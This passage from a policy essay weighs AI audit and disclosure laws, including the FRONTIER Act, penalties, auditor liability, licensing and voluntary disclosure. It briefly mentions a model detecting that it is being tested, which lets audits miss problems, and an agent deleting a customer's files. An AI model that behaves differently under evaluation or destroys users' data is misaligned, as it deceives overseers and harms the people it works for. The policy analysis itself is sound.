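Developers might produce long reports that satisfy every rule but tell readers very little. Murray quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who wrote that after reading companies' disclosures about complex financial contracts, "all I end up knowing is that I don't know" what they hold. Requiring numbers and a short summary would help, as would letting auditors choose some of the tests without warning, though auditors will still tend to check what is easiest to count.

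Large penalties could also make honest developers less open. Anthropic and others publish alarming findings about their own models, and a cautious lawyer might cut those findings if any error in them could bring a fine. That risk depends partly on which statements the law covers. Illinois bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the FRONTIER Act's ban for developers mostly covers knowingly false statements in required reports.

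The narrower ban seems better for candor. It would let a company publish early research without treating every sentence as a legal statement, and laws on fraud and false advertising would still apply to lies elsewhere. The law should also sharply reduce the fine for developers that correct an error before the auditor finds it. If Larkfield's product team had admitted the error in April, the company should have paid very little.

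### False reassurance

A clean audit might persuade people that a model is safe when the auditor has only confirmed that the developer's claims are true, and true claims can describe a dangerous model. Auditors will also miss things, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

Each audit opinion should cover named claims, model versions and dates, and list what the auditor couldn't examine. The FRONTIER Act would require its licensed checkers to describe such limits. It would also require officials to revoke a checker's license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the checker had warned about the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

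However, the bill would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This goes too far, since a careless auditor would risk only its license. The design would instead use the more limited protection that Brundage and colleagues propose.

None of this will stop companies from advertising a clean audit. If the public hears only "independently audited", the audit could do some harm even if the auditor did everything right.

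### Liability, licensing or voluntary disclosure instead

Some people would rather rely on lawsuits. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to prevent it, and the choice of precautions would be left to them instead of to regulators, who usually know less about the models. This works best for ordinary harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. But a developer worth $20 billion can't pay for a $200 billion disaster, and victims can't sue if they never find out which model harmed them, although audited reports would give them better evidence.

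Licensing is the strongest alternative for severe risks. A government could require developers to get approval before releasing the most capable models, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. Under a reporting law, a developer can disclose a frightening test result and release the model anyway, whereas a licensing agency could block the release. But the agency would need a standard for what counts as safe enough, and nobody has agreed on one. It would also have great power over a few very valuable companies, and might delay useful models for no good reason.

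As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Final orders would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and developers could challenge them in court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. This power would work well alongside a reporting law, because officials need reliable information to use it sensibly.

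Voluntary disclosure is cheaper than mandatory disclosure and can change as fast as the technology. It also avoids most of the constitutional problems, and companies may be more candid when they face no penalty. METR gained access to several leading developers without any law requiring it. But developers can withdraw voluntary promises when they become expensive, and several have already weakened theirs. Voluntary disclosure is most useful for new kinds of research, where legislators don't yet know what to ask for, and least useful for bad news about a product that a company is about to sell.
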